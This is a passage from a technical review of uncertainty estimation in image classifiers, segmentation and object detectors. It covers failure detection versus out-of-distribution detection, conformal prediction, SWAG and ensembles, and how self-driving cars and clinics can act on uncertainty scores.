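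Medical scans show the same mismatch. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), networks outlined organs and lesions well on some scans from shifted sources and failed on some scans from familiar sources, especially in the Covid and kidney tumour datasets. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) therefore reports two AUROCs for each method, one for detecting shifted images and one for detecting failures.

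Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticise research on out-of-distribution detection because most papers have the stated aim of catching a classifier's mistakes but test whether a score can recognise images from another dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) goes further and questions whether the standard detectors can even tell if an image is out-of-distribution.

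The Mahalanobis distance shows how far apart the two jobs can be. Like DDU's feature density, it compares an image's features $z$ with the class centres $\mu_c$:

$$d^2=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The covariance $\Sigma$ makes a deviation count for more in directions where features normally vary little. In the tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, this distance was the best score for detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs, but it could not separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary photographs. Its lead in detecting corrupted photographs came after they had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength, and the lead vanished when they made the corruptions one level stronger. DDU came last at detecting the corrupted photographs, with an AUROC of 0.675.

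A system can use a separate score for each job. The rank correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary network was 0.15, so the two scores give largely different information. Each score needs its own threshold. If each raises false alarms on 1% of frames, the two together can raise them on up to 2%.

### Can anything beat plain softmax confidence?

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on six image collections. The test images included ordinary and corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes. They evaluated the scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. For new classes, they counted every unfamiliar image as a failure and left out the errors on familiar images. The table gives some of their results for convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000. ConfidNet trains an extra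 output to predict the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

| Score | iWildCam, ordinary | iWildCam, unseen species | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 62.3 | 217 | 70.2 | 289 | 226 |
| Largest raw class score | 90.2 | 240 | 87.6 | 312 | 221 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 214 | 72.7 | 290 | 224 |
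| Softmax confidence, 50 dropout passes | 52.6 | 180 | 67.0 | 269 | 226 |
| Expected entropy, 50 dropout passes | 54.1 | 175 | 72.5 | 274 | 223 |
| Mutual information, 50 dropout passes | 53.5 | 218 | 76.9 | 282 | 227 |

Softmax confidence, with or without dropout, was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. If mutual information measured epistemic uncertainty, it should have done well on new classes, but expected entropy did much better than mutual information on the unseen species.

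With a pretrained vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance did better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 when the unknown images came from CIFAR-10 (219 against 238). It did worse on iWildCam's unseen species (360 against 267) and on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs (83.4 against 69.0). Dropout could also make results worse, raising the transformer's AURC from 62.5 to 304 on shifted tissue images.

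Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding makes softmax confidence look worse at finding errors than it is. If a two-class network's preferred class leads by 18 points on one image and 25 on another, its confidence is about 0.99999998 on the first and even closer to 1 on the second. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1, so the program can no longer rank the two images by confidence. This rounding affected 82% of CIFAR-10 images with the vision transformer. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for finding errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Dividing the class scores by a temperature before the softmax also reduces the problem.

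Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, repeated the comparison with 22 scores on four collections of small photographs. Softmax confidence and similar scores were again best at detecting wrong answers, for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Other scores were better at detecting unknown images, and the best choice depended on the network and on how much the images differed from the training images. For the convolutional network, raw class scores worked well when the differences were small, and distances between features worked well when they were large. For the transformer, the best scores were mostly those that compress an image's features and measure how much is lost. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise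 notes that careful evaluations rarely find elaborate scores better than simple ones at detecting failures.

The two large comparisons show that a more elaborate score rarely improves on softmax confidence, but they tested neither SWAG nor deep ensembles, so they leave open whether averaging several networks before computing the confidence helps. Mucsányi and colleagues tested both. On ImageNet, most methods had an AUROC for finding errors within 0.014 of an ordinary network's, so an engineer should expect only a small gain in ranking, though a better network can still make fewer errors. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) describes one leading failure-detection method as a training recipe that combines SWA with a search for flat regions of the loss.

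### Setting the threshold from costs

Let a miss, meaning a wrong answer without an alarm, cost $C_M$, and let a false alarm cost $C_F$. Assume that an alarm on a wrong answer costs nothing. If the answer is wrong with probability $r$, staying silent has an expected cost of $rC_M$ and raising an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-r)C_F$. The alarm is cheaper when

$$r>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

If missing an error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%.

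The rule works only with calibrated probabilities. In the earlier example of 100 frames, the network was right on 72 of the 80 frames where its confidence was 0.95, and on 10 of the 20 where it was 0.65. Suppose a miss has a loss of 12 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, so the limit is $1/13$, or about 0.077. The stated confidence implies a 0.05 chance of error on each of the 80 frames, so the system stays silent on them. It raises alarms only on the other 20, and the total loss is $8\times12+10=106$. The true error rate on the 80 frames is 0.10, which is above the limit, and raising an alarm on all 100 frames would have reduced the total loss to 82.

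Mutual information and feature distances aren't probabilities of error. For these measures, the engineer can try every threshold on labelled validation images and choose the one with the lowest total cost. Traub and colleagues describe another common approach: setting a maximum error rate, such as 5%, for the answers the system accepts, and choosing the threshold that achieves it.

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 360 false alarms an hour. If the network is wrong on one frame in 10,000, it makes about 3.6 errors an hour. Even if the system catches all of them, about 99% of its alarms are false. Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a rate of about 0.003%.

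Requiring three alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but by much less than it would if frames were independent. With independent frames, a 1% rate would become one in a million, or one false alarm in about 28 hours. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so whatever confuses the system in one frame will probably confuse it in the next two. The engineer has to measure the real reduction on recorded drives. The rule also delays a genuine alarm by at least 0.2 seconds.

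A threshold that works on familiar images may let far more errors through after a shift, even if the score ranks images as well as before. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the AUROC for finding errors stayed almost constant on ImageNet as corruption cut accuracy to below 25%, but fell along with accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even if a system catches 90% of errors both before and after a shift, the number it misses rises from 5 to 75 per 1,000 images when the network's error rate rises from 5% to 75%.

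### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. For a classifier it has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05, and set aside $n$ labelled calibration images that the network did not train on.
2. Give each calibration image the score $s_i=1-p(y_i\mid x_i)$, which is high when the network assigned little probability to the correct class.
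3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat Q$, where $k=(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new image, output every class $c$ with $1-p(c\mid x)\le\hat Q$.

With 99 calibration images and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns an image probabilities of 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04 for pedestrian, cyclist and empty road, the set is {pedestrian}. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}.

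The guarantee follows from a counting argument. Suppose the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, so

$$P\bigl(y\in\text{set}(x)\bigr)\ge1-\alpha$$

The argument doesn't require the network to be accurate or calibrated. A poor network simply gets larger sets.

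The same method also works for numerical predictions. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the future positions of road users. The score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, measured separately along the route and across it. If the threshold across the route is 1.8 metres, the interval extends 1.8 metres to either side of the prediction. Errors at neighbouring moments are related, so the paper also models the errors at different moments jointly.

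### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over all images. If the sets contain the correct answer on 97% of daytime frames and 77% of night-time frames, and a tenth of the frames are at night, the overall coverage is $0.9\times97\%+0.1\times77\%=95\%$. The system meets a 95% guarantee even though its sets miss the correct answer on almost a quarter of night-time frames.

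Calibrating separately for day and night gives each condition its own guarantee, but each then needs enough labelled data. Shu and colleagues calibrate separately for driving scenarios such as intersections and roundabouts. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from a single set of 99 images typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. With 999 images, the difference is about 0.7 points.

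A planner could treat every set with more than one class as an alarm, but the coverage guarantee doesn't hold separately for the frames without an alarm. Suppose 40 of 100 frames get a set of all three classes, which always includes the right one, and the other 60 get a single class, which is wrong for five of them. Overall coverage is 95%, but the system is wrong on 8.3% of the frames without an alarm.

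Under distribution shift, new images and calibration images are no longer exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. If half the frames in the example are taken at night instead of a tenth, coverage falls to 87%. One repair is to weight the calibration images to match the new conditions, so that night images count five times as much as before and day images a little over half as much. This works only if the calibration set includes night images and the engineer knows how the mix has changed. Weighting can't correct for snow if no calibration image shows it.

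Another method is to adjust the threshold during use. A trajectory predictor can check within seconds whether the road user stayed inside the predicted interval, then widen its intervals after a miss and narrow them after a success. If the widening step is 19 times as large as the narrowing step, about 5% of the intervals miss in the long run. This average doesn't guarantee a low miss rate just after conditions change. Shu and colleagues propose updating the calibration with positions recorded by roadside sensors, but they haven't tested the idea. An object classifier rarely gets such feedback, because nobody labels the frames as the car drives.

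None of these repairs helps when the object is a moose and the only classes are pedestrian, cyclist and empty road. No prediction set can contain the correct answer, because moose isn't one of the classes. The system needs a separate detector for unknown objects.

### Deliberately altered images

Someone can also change an image on purpose to make a network fail. *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, 2025) reproduces a well-known 2015 example by Goodfellow and colleagues. A classifier recognised a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small for a person to see, it classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

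When an attacker alters an image to raise the softmax confidence in a wrong answer, that confidence gives no warning. Other uncertainty scores may rise for some altered images, but an attacker who knows the score can try to alter the image in a way that keeps it low too. The standard conformal guarantee doesn't apply, since an attacker's images aren't exchangeable with the calibration images. Tests on fog, blur or unfamiliar animals therefore give little evidence of how well a warning system works against deliberate tampering, and a team that expects tampering has to test for it separately.

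## Uncertainty for pixels, objects and depth

Most results so far concern networks that give a whole image one label. Driving also requires locating pedestrians and estimating their distance. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, an object detector outputs a set of labelled boxes, and a depth network estimates the distance at each pixel. SWAG, dropout and ensembles work with all three, because they only require running a network several times with different weights. But segmentation and depth networks then produce hundreds of thousands of uncertainty values per image, and a detector can output a different number of boxes on each run.

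### A network that predicts its own noise

Ordinary training for depth minimises the squared error and treats every pixel as equally reliable. Kendall and Gal instead have the network output two numbers for each pixel, a distance $\hat y_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. With $D$ pixels and measured distances $y_i$, the loss is

$$L=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\frac12\ln\sigma_i^2\right]$$

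Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian. Nobody has to label the uncertainty, because the distance errors alone determine which variances give a low loss. A large variance makes an error cheaper through the first term but costs more through the second. For a single pixel the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error:

| Predicted variance | Loss with an error of 0.5 m | Loss with an error of 4 m |
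|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 1.89 |

The variance also controls how strongly each pixel affects training. The slope of a pixel's loss with respect to its predicted distance is $(\hat y_i-y_i)/\sigma_i^2$. With a fixed variance of 1, the slope for the pixel with the 4-metre error is eight times as large as the slope for the one with the 0.5-metre error. With the best variances, 16 and 0.25, the slopes are 0.25 and 2, so the noisy pixel's slope is only an eighth as large as the other's. The same mechanism weakens the effect of wrong labels.

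A network's only input is the image, so it learns to set the variance to the typical squared error of pixels that look alike, such as those on glass or distant buildings, rather than to each individual error. Pixels that are difficult but learnable also have large errors early in training, so the network may give them a large variance, which under the formula slows later improvement on them.

Kendall and Gal's networks output $\ln\sigma_i^2$ rather than $\sigma_i^2$, which avoids division by zero. In their experiments, Kendall and Gal also replaced the squared error with the absolute error, which usually worked better. Segmentation has no distance error, so the network predicts a noise level for the class scores. The program adds random noise of that size to the scores many times and averages the softmax outputs. This takes little time because only the last step is repeated.

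### What the learned variance captures

Learned variance describes aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, Kendall and Gal ran the network 50 times with dropout and measured how much its predictions varied. They tested both uncertainty estimates on street scenes (CamVid), indoor rooms (NYUv2) and outdoor depth images (Make3D). Segmentation scores are intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over classes.

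| Model | CamVid, IoU | NYUv2, IoU | Make3D, relative error | Make3D, root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 67.1% | 36.5% | 0.167 | 3.92 |
| With learned variance | 67.4% | 37.1% | 0.149 | 3.93 |
| With dropout | 67.2% | 36.7% | 0.162 | 3.87 |
| With both | 67.5% | 37.3% | 0.149 | 4.08 |

The segmentation gains are below one percentage point, and the results don't include variation between runs. The learned variance gave a clearer improvement in depth, reducing the relative error by 11%, but using both methods made the root mean squared error worse. This may be a side effect of discounting noisy pixels. Distant points tend to be noisy, and their large errors count heavily when squared.

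Kendall and Gal also trained depth networks on a quarter, half or all of Make3D and tested them on Make3D and on the unfamiliar rooms of NYUv2:

| Training images | Test images | Average learned variance | Average dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
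| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Dropout variance fell with more training data and rose on the unfamiliar rooms, while the learned variance did neither. This supports the usual interpretation of the two kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't give engineers a usable threshold, because a threshold chosen for one network could fail after retraining. The network trained on all of Make3D had a lower dropout variance on unfamiliar rooms (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of it had on familiar scenes (7.73).

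The separation is less clean for segmentation. The aleatoric score of Kendall and Gal's street-scene network rose from 0.111 on streets to 0.264 in rooms, although they conclude that aleatoric uncertainty doesn't increase on unfamiliar data. The dropout score rose far more, by a factor of almost nine. Discarding doubtful pixels using either kind of uncertainty alone gave very similar results.

The other difference is running time. The network took 150 milliseconds to process a 640 by 480 pixel image, and the learned variance added almost nothing to that. Fifty dropout passes often made it 50 times slower, or about 7.5 seconds per image.

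### Ensembles and dropout on real roads

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, trained networks only on computer-generated scenes and tested them on real ones. For street-scene segmentation, they trained on 2,975 synthetic images and tested on 500 photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. The other task was depth completion, in which the network gets a camera image and a laser scan covering about 4% of the pixels and must fill in the distances for the rest.

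They scored how well uncertainty ranked the pixels by removing the most uncertain ones step by step and measuring the error in the rest. A perfect score means that this gives the same result as removing the pixels with the largest true errors. For depth, they also checked calibration. A 90% interval around each predicted distance should contain the true distance for 90% of pixels. They measured the gap between the interval's level and the share of pixels it actually contained, and averaged it over 100 levels.

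In depth completion, the ensemble was better than dropout at ranking pixels by uncertainty, and its advantage in calibration was larger. Its calibration improved with more networks, while dropout's got steadily worse with more passes. In the street scenes, the ensemble went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident as networks were added, but dropout remained somewhat overconfident even with 16 passes.

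This is good evidence because Gustafsson and colleagues trained 33 networks for the depth ensembles and 26 for the segmentation ensembles, and compared many random groups of them. The segmentation ensembles helped even though the main part of each network started from the same pretrained weights. But the study doesn't settle the matter for every kind of shift. Postels and colleagues found dropout slightly better than an ensemble at detecting misclassified pixels in corrupted Cityscapes images. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning might close the gap on individual tasks.

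### From a map to one number

A planner or a doctor often needs to know whether to trust the prediction for a whole image, so a program has to combine the pixels' uncertainty scores into one. The simplest way is to add or average them. But pixels along the outlines of objects can dominate the result. They are nearly always somewhat uncertain, because a single pixel there can contain parts of two objects.

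Summing entropy over all pixels can rank a busy street as more uncertain than a quieter street with a moose in it. Suppose an image has a million pixels, of which 40,000 lie on outlines and have an entropy of 0.5 each, while the rest have zero entropy. The total is 20,000. A moose that covers 50 by 50 pixels with an entropy of 0.6 each raises the total to 21,500, but a street with 10% more outlines and no moose has a total of 22,000.

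Pooling over patches works better in this case. The program slides a window of 50 by 50 pixels over the map and keeps the highest average. The window that contains the moose averages 0.6, while a window crossed by a single outline four pixels wide averages only 0.04. But a distant moose of 10 by 10 pixels would give its window an average of 0.024, so the window size has to suit the objects that matter.

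The best pooling method therefore depends on where the uncertainty should appear. *Better than Average* (2026) proposes pooling methods that account for the position of uncertain pixels, and one of its tests uses lung nodules in CT scans. According to the paper, a network trained on benign nodules should be more uncertain along the edges of malignant ones, which are typically larger. When a nodule's texture is unfamiliar, the uncertainty should rise inside it instead. A plain average cannot distinguish these cases because it ignores where the uncertain pixels are.

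Uncertainty at object edges partly reflects disagreement among annotators. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compares two observers who traced the blood vessels in photographs of the retina. They disagreed on 5.3% of pixels, and 91.7% of the disagreement lay within a two-pixel band around the vessel boundaries. Mutual information identified the disputed pixels fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 for dropout. Among those pixels, however, every uncertainty score performed close to chance.

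All the scores performed worse near boundaries than over the whole image, and often worse still on thin vessels. Disagreement between observers doesn't fully explain this, because leaving out the disputed pixels removed less than half of the drop. A hospital that tests a score on whole images may therefore overestimate how well it works on the fine vessels a doctor wants to check.

### Is there an object at all?

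Radiologists can disagree about whether a nodule exists as well as about its outline. Four radiologists annotated each of the 1,018 scans in the LIDC-IDRI lung collection. *Is segmentation uncertainty useful?* (2021) reports that in image patches where at least one radiologist marked a lesion, half the annotations were blank on average.

A per-pixel entropy map can fail to show doubt about whether an object exists at all. If a network gives every pixel inside a nodule a probability of 0.98 and those on its edge 0.5, the map shows a bright ring around a dark centre. A doctor would read this as a nodule that is certainly present, with doubt only about its outline, even if two of four radiologists would have marked nothing.

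*ValUES* (2024), a framework for testing uncertainty methods in segmentation, limits its LIDC-IDRI data to the 901 nodules that have four reference outlines. This should exclude nodules that some radiologists left unmarked, so the results give little evidence of how well a method represents uncertainty about whether a nodule exists.

Per-pixel probabilities don't fully describe the uncertainty, even when they are correct. If half the radiologists mark all 100 pixels of a nodule and half mark none, the correct probability is 0.5 for every pixel. A program that drew each pixel independently with that probability would produce random speckles and almost never an empty image. The program should instead draw whole outlines, in which the 100 pixels appear or disappear together. The share of empty outlines then estimates the chance that there is no nodule.

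*Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020) takes this approach and models how the labels of different pixels vary together. It argues that uncertainty scores computed pixel by pixel are unsuitable for segmentation, and instead measures how diverse the sampled outlines are and how closely their distribution matches the radiologists' outlines. Pixel-by-pixel scores are unsuitable for judging whether an object is there, but they can still serve a system that only needs to find wrong pixels.

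### Boxes, and objects that have none

An object detector that runs ten times with different weights produces ten lists of boxes, in no fixed order and of different lengths. To compute an uncertainty, a program has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. A common measure of how well two boxes match is their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes that are 10 pixels wide and 20 high, with one shifted 2 pixels to the right of the other, share 160 of the 240 pixels they cover, so their IoU is 0.67.

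A simple procedure takes the boxes one at a time, adding each to an existing group if the overlap is large enough and otherwise starting a new group. Each group gives several kinds of uncertainty. If the left edge of a pedestrian's box lies at pixels 100, 102 and 104 in three runs, the edge's position has a standard deviation of 2 pixels. The class probabilities in a group can be averaged as before.

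The number of boxes in a group matters too. If only four of ten runs find the pedestrian, each with a confidence of 0.9, the average over the four boxes is 0.9. Counting the other six runs as zero gives 0.36, which reflects the uncertainty of the detection much better.

Matching can go wrong in crowded scenes. A cyclist's box may overlap heavily with that of a pedestrian behind, so the program may merge the two and report one object of uncertain class instead of two clear objects. Outlines cause less confusion because each pixel usually belongs to only one object. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) matches each predicted object to the outline from the previous run that has the smallest sum of squared differences over all pixels.

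If every run misses the object, there are no boxes to match and so no uncertainty estimate, as with the truck in the Florida crash. Detectors usually discard boxes below a confidence threshold, so lowering the threshold may recover a weak detection, but it also lets through more false ones.

Calibration scores don't account for missed objects. Suppose 100 pedestrians cross a car's path, and a detector reports 80 boxes with a confidence of 0.95, of which 76 are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but it has missed 24 pedestrians. A team has to count missed objects separately. The team can also run a segmentation network alongside the detector, because a segmentation network gives a value for every pixel, including those where the detector found nothing.

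### How far do results carry over?

Smith and Ferrie tested how much uncertainty estimates depend on the choice of data and network. They used Cityscapes and VIPER, a dataset of simulated driving scenes. Their networks all used the Mask2Former design and differed only in the backbone, which extracts features from the image. They tried ResNet50, Swin-B and DINOv2 as backbones. The last is a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images.

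They compared 39 configurations. One was a single ordinary pass, and the others used various numbers and combinations of three kinds of sample: Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation and earlier video frames. Test-time augmentation runs the network on altered copies of the image, such as a mirror image, and reverses the alteration in the output. With earlier frames, the program shifts the old predictions to fit the current frame, using an estimate of how each pixel has moved.

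Smith and Ferrie tested how well each configuration identified images with many errors, identified images that contain an unknown object, and gave calibrated pixel probabilities. They ran these tests for ordinary segmentation, which labels pixels by class, and for panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects, such as two parked cars.

Compared with the single pass, results ranged from gains of around 75% to losses of around 100%, and no combination of dataset and backbone gave reliable gains. A single pass was often the best choice for finding faulty images in panoptic segmentation. Samples brought double-digit percentage gains in detecting unknown objects, and often in calibration. Combining several kinds of sample mainly helped the calibration of ordinary segmentation. Elsewhere, a combination usually scored near the average of its parts.

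Using earlier frames worked very well for detecting unknown objects, but mostly because the test added the unknown object only to the current frame. The current frame therefore always differed from the earlier ones. A moose that has been standing in the road for five seconds would appear in all of the frames, so they would not differ in this way. The method could still help detect objects that appear suddenly.

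When Smith and Ferrie trained networks on one dataset and tested them on the other, absolute performance fell sharply, but the gains over a single pass varied no more than before. They recommend starting with a single pass in settings where errors do little harm. This advice is sensible for the methods they tested, but those didn't include deep ensembles or SWAG, so their results don't contradict the advantage that Gustafsson and colleagues found for ensembles.

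Test-time augmentation deserves more attention because it works with any trained network. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, compared it with dropout on retinal vessels. Six flipped or rotated copies of each image gave an AUROC of 0.881 for detecting misclassified pixels, compared with 0.722 for 30 dropout passes, and ran three times as fast. On photographs from two other datasets, the AUROC stayed above 0.83, although the segmentation got worse.

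The comparison may be unfair to dropout. Maganti applied it only just before the final layer, so all 30 passes used the same features. He also scored dropout by mutual information and the altered copies by variance. In *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, the two methods were almost equal at finding pixels where the observers disagreed.

### Unknown objects on the road

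Road-anomaly benchmarks test, usually pixel by pixel, whether a network's uncertainty rises on objects outside its classes. When set to detect 95% of anomalies, Franchi and colleagues' method had false-alarm rates of 22% and 29% on two driving datasets.

These rates are far too high for a car to act on each flagged pixel. In an image of a million pixels, a moose of 2,500 pixels would give 2,375 correct alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 29%, about 289,000 ordinary pixels would also raise an alarm, so fewer than 1% of the flagged pixels would belong to the moose. At 22%, the share would still be about 1%. Neither the false-alarm rate nor the AUROC depends on how rare the unknown pixels are, so a team should also measure what share of the alarms are correct and whether the system finds each object at least once.

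The evidence that larger pretrained networks do better is mixed. Smith and Ferrie report that foundation models dominated the rankings of the BRAVO challenge, a benchmark for the reliability of road-scene segmentation. In their own tests, however, the foundation model DINOv2 did not do better and was no more robust when the dataset changed. They had difficulty training DINOv2, so this result is weak evidence against foundation models, but it is a good reason not to choose a network by its ranking.

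### SWAG on images and maps

Few studies have tested SWAG on pixel, object or depth predictions. The street-scene comparisons by Gustafsson and colleagues and by Smith and Ferrie do not include it. Christensen and colleagues used it to segment medical images, and SIFARI used it to map the uncertainty in reconstructed radio-telescope images, but neither task resembles road-scene perception.

*Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (Ekmekci and Cetin, 2025) provides a direct comparison with ensembles for networks that reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements. Such a network can generate many plausible images from the same measurements, and the variation among them represents aleatoric uncertainty. Ekmekci and Cetin train five copies of the network and use the variation between the copies' average images as epistemic uncertainty. In CT scans, epistemic uncertainty fell as they added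 training data and rose clearly around metal implants, which were absent from the training data.

Because training five copies of a network takes a lot of compute, the study also tested SWAG and dropout on a smaller problem, restoring handwritten digits from 10% of their pixels. The ensemble gave the best images and the best predictive likelihood. SWAG had a better likelihood than single networks but produced slightly worse images. Dropout's results depended on where the dropout layers were. Adding new layers could damage the images severely, while switching on the ones already in the network worked much better.

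This is a weak test of SWAG because it used only 25 test images, five sampled networks and the diagonal version of SWAG, which ignores how weights vary together. The ensemble also took five times as much training. The result fits the image-classification comparisons, in which ensembles usually beat a single SWAG model, but it doesn't show how full SWAG would perform on street scenes.

Each network sampled from SWAG labels the whole image at once, so a program can count how many samples contain a nodule or a pedestrian instead of adding up pixel scores. Ensembles also allow this, and their members may disagree more about whether an object exists because they come from different modes.

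SWAG's computing time is also a drawback on a moving car. With the segmentation network that Mukhoti and colleagues timed, 30 SWAG samples would take about eight seconds per image, compared with 1.4 seconds for an ensemble of five. Medical segmentation is a more promising place to test full SWAG against an ensemble because speed matters less there.

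## Acting on uncertainty in vehicles, robots and clinics

An uncertainty score prevents harm only if the system responds in time and the response is safe. A car can slow down, rely on another sensor, hand control to a simpler system or alert the driver. A clinic can ask a doctor to look at the scan, and the doctor usually has hours to do so.

### The time budget

Suppose one forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and the camera delivers a frame every 100 milliseconds. Thirty SWAG samples run one after another take 600 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 12 metres. Five ensemble members run the same way take 100 milliseconds, which leaves no time for planning before the next frame.

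Running the five networks in parallel brings the total time back to about 20 milliseconds, but the car then needs roughly five times the computing hardware and power. Running them as one batch on a single processor helps only if a single pass leaves part of that processor idle.

Sampling only the last layer is faster. If the earlier layers take 19 milliseconds and the last takes one, 30 samples need 49 milliseconds. But all 30 samples share the same features, so if a moose's features match a cyclist's, the predictions will vary no more for the moose than for the cyclist.

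Drawing fewer samples makes rare disagreement between networks easier to miss. If one in ten sampled networks would give a different answer for an object, three samples will all agree 73% of the time, and 30 samples only 4%.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the average prediction $\bar p$ of a group of teachers. For each image the student's prediction $q$ has the loss

$$L=-\sum_c\bar p_c\ln q_c$$

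which is lowest when $q=\bar p$. The teachers supply the targets, so the engineer can also use unlabelled road footage. In the car only the student runs, in 20 milliseconds.

A student trained on the teachers' average prediction loses their disagreement. The three networks in the first section's example averaged 0.5 for both the figure in the rain and the moose, but disagreed only about the moose (0.95, 0.5 and 0.05). A perfect student would output 0.5 for both. It could instead output a Dirichlet distribution fitted to the teachers' spread. The moose's three predictions have a variance of 0.135, and a two-class Dirichlet with a mean of 0.5 has a variance of $0.25/(S+1)$, so the student should learn $S\approx0.85$. For the figure in the rain, $S$ should be as large as possible. Evidential networks have no such target for $S$. However, the student learns to match its teachers only on the images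 used for distillation, and may not match them on a moose if none of those images resembled one.

An engineer could also run one network on every frame and the others only when the first gives a high uncertainty estimate. This saves most of the computation, but the other networks don't run when the first is wrong and its uncertainty estimate is low. Single-pass methods avoid repeated passes, but they have the weaknesses described earlier.

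### Repeated frames are weak evidence

A camera that records ten frames a second gives the planner ten looks at an object every second. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of $\rho$, the average over $n$ frames is only as reliable as the average over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. With ten frames and $\rho=0.9$, that is 1.1 frames. The correlation is high because the cause of an error, such as snow on a traffic light, usually persists from frame to frame.

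A planner becomes overconfident if it ignores that successive frames can share the same error. Schäfers and colleagues propose an update rule in which the planner multiplies its belief from earlier frames by the classifier's probabilities for the new one and rescales the result. Suppose a snow-covered light is red, but the classifier gives green a probability of 0.8 in each of five frames. If the planner starts from even odds, each frame multiplies the odds of green by four. After five frames they reach 1,024 to 1, a probability of 0.999. If all five frames show the same snow, they justify hardly more confidence than one.

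Schäfers and colleagues' weighting rule mixes the classifier's probabilities with equal ones. For two colours and an uncertainty score $u$ below 0.5, a probability $p$ becomes $u/2+(1-u)p$. With $u=0.3$, a probability of 0.8 for green becomes 0.71, but after five such frames the belief in green is still 0.989. Their simulations draw a new image at every step, so they don't test persistent errors. A planner could count a new frame as fresh evidence only once the viewing angle has changed noticeably, or get a reading from another sensor.

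Their results also show that responding to uncertainty can make performance worse. At a simulated intersection with real photographs of traffic lights, discarding uncertain readings helped when many of the images were noisy. With clean images, it lowered the average score from −3.57 to −4.47 (perfect perception scored −3.32). In another simulated world, where the agent had to recognise flowers, stricter thresholds made results worse even with noise. Schäfers and colleagues suspect that the classifier had narrowed the options to a few flowers and correctly ruled out the rest, so discarding its uncertain readings lost useful information.

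### Slowing down

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows to 60% of its speed needs only 36% of the distance to stop. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this idea to a driverless racing car on tracks marked out with cones. A network looks at the camera image and classifies the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. It can also assign belief to a set of classes, such as "medium or hard left", before converting everything into seven probabilities. The car's software then scales the speed requested by the planner according to the entropy of those probabilities:

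| Entropy, in bits | Number of equally likely classes with that entropy | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | Fewer than 4.6 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 4.6 to 4.9 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 4.9 to 5.3 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 5.3 to 6.1 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | More than 6.1 | 0% (throttle cut) |

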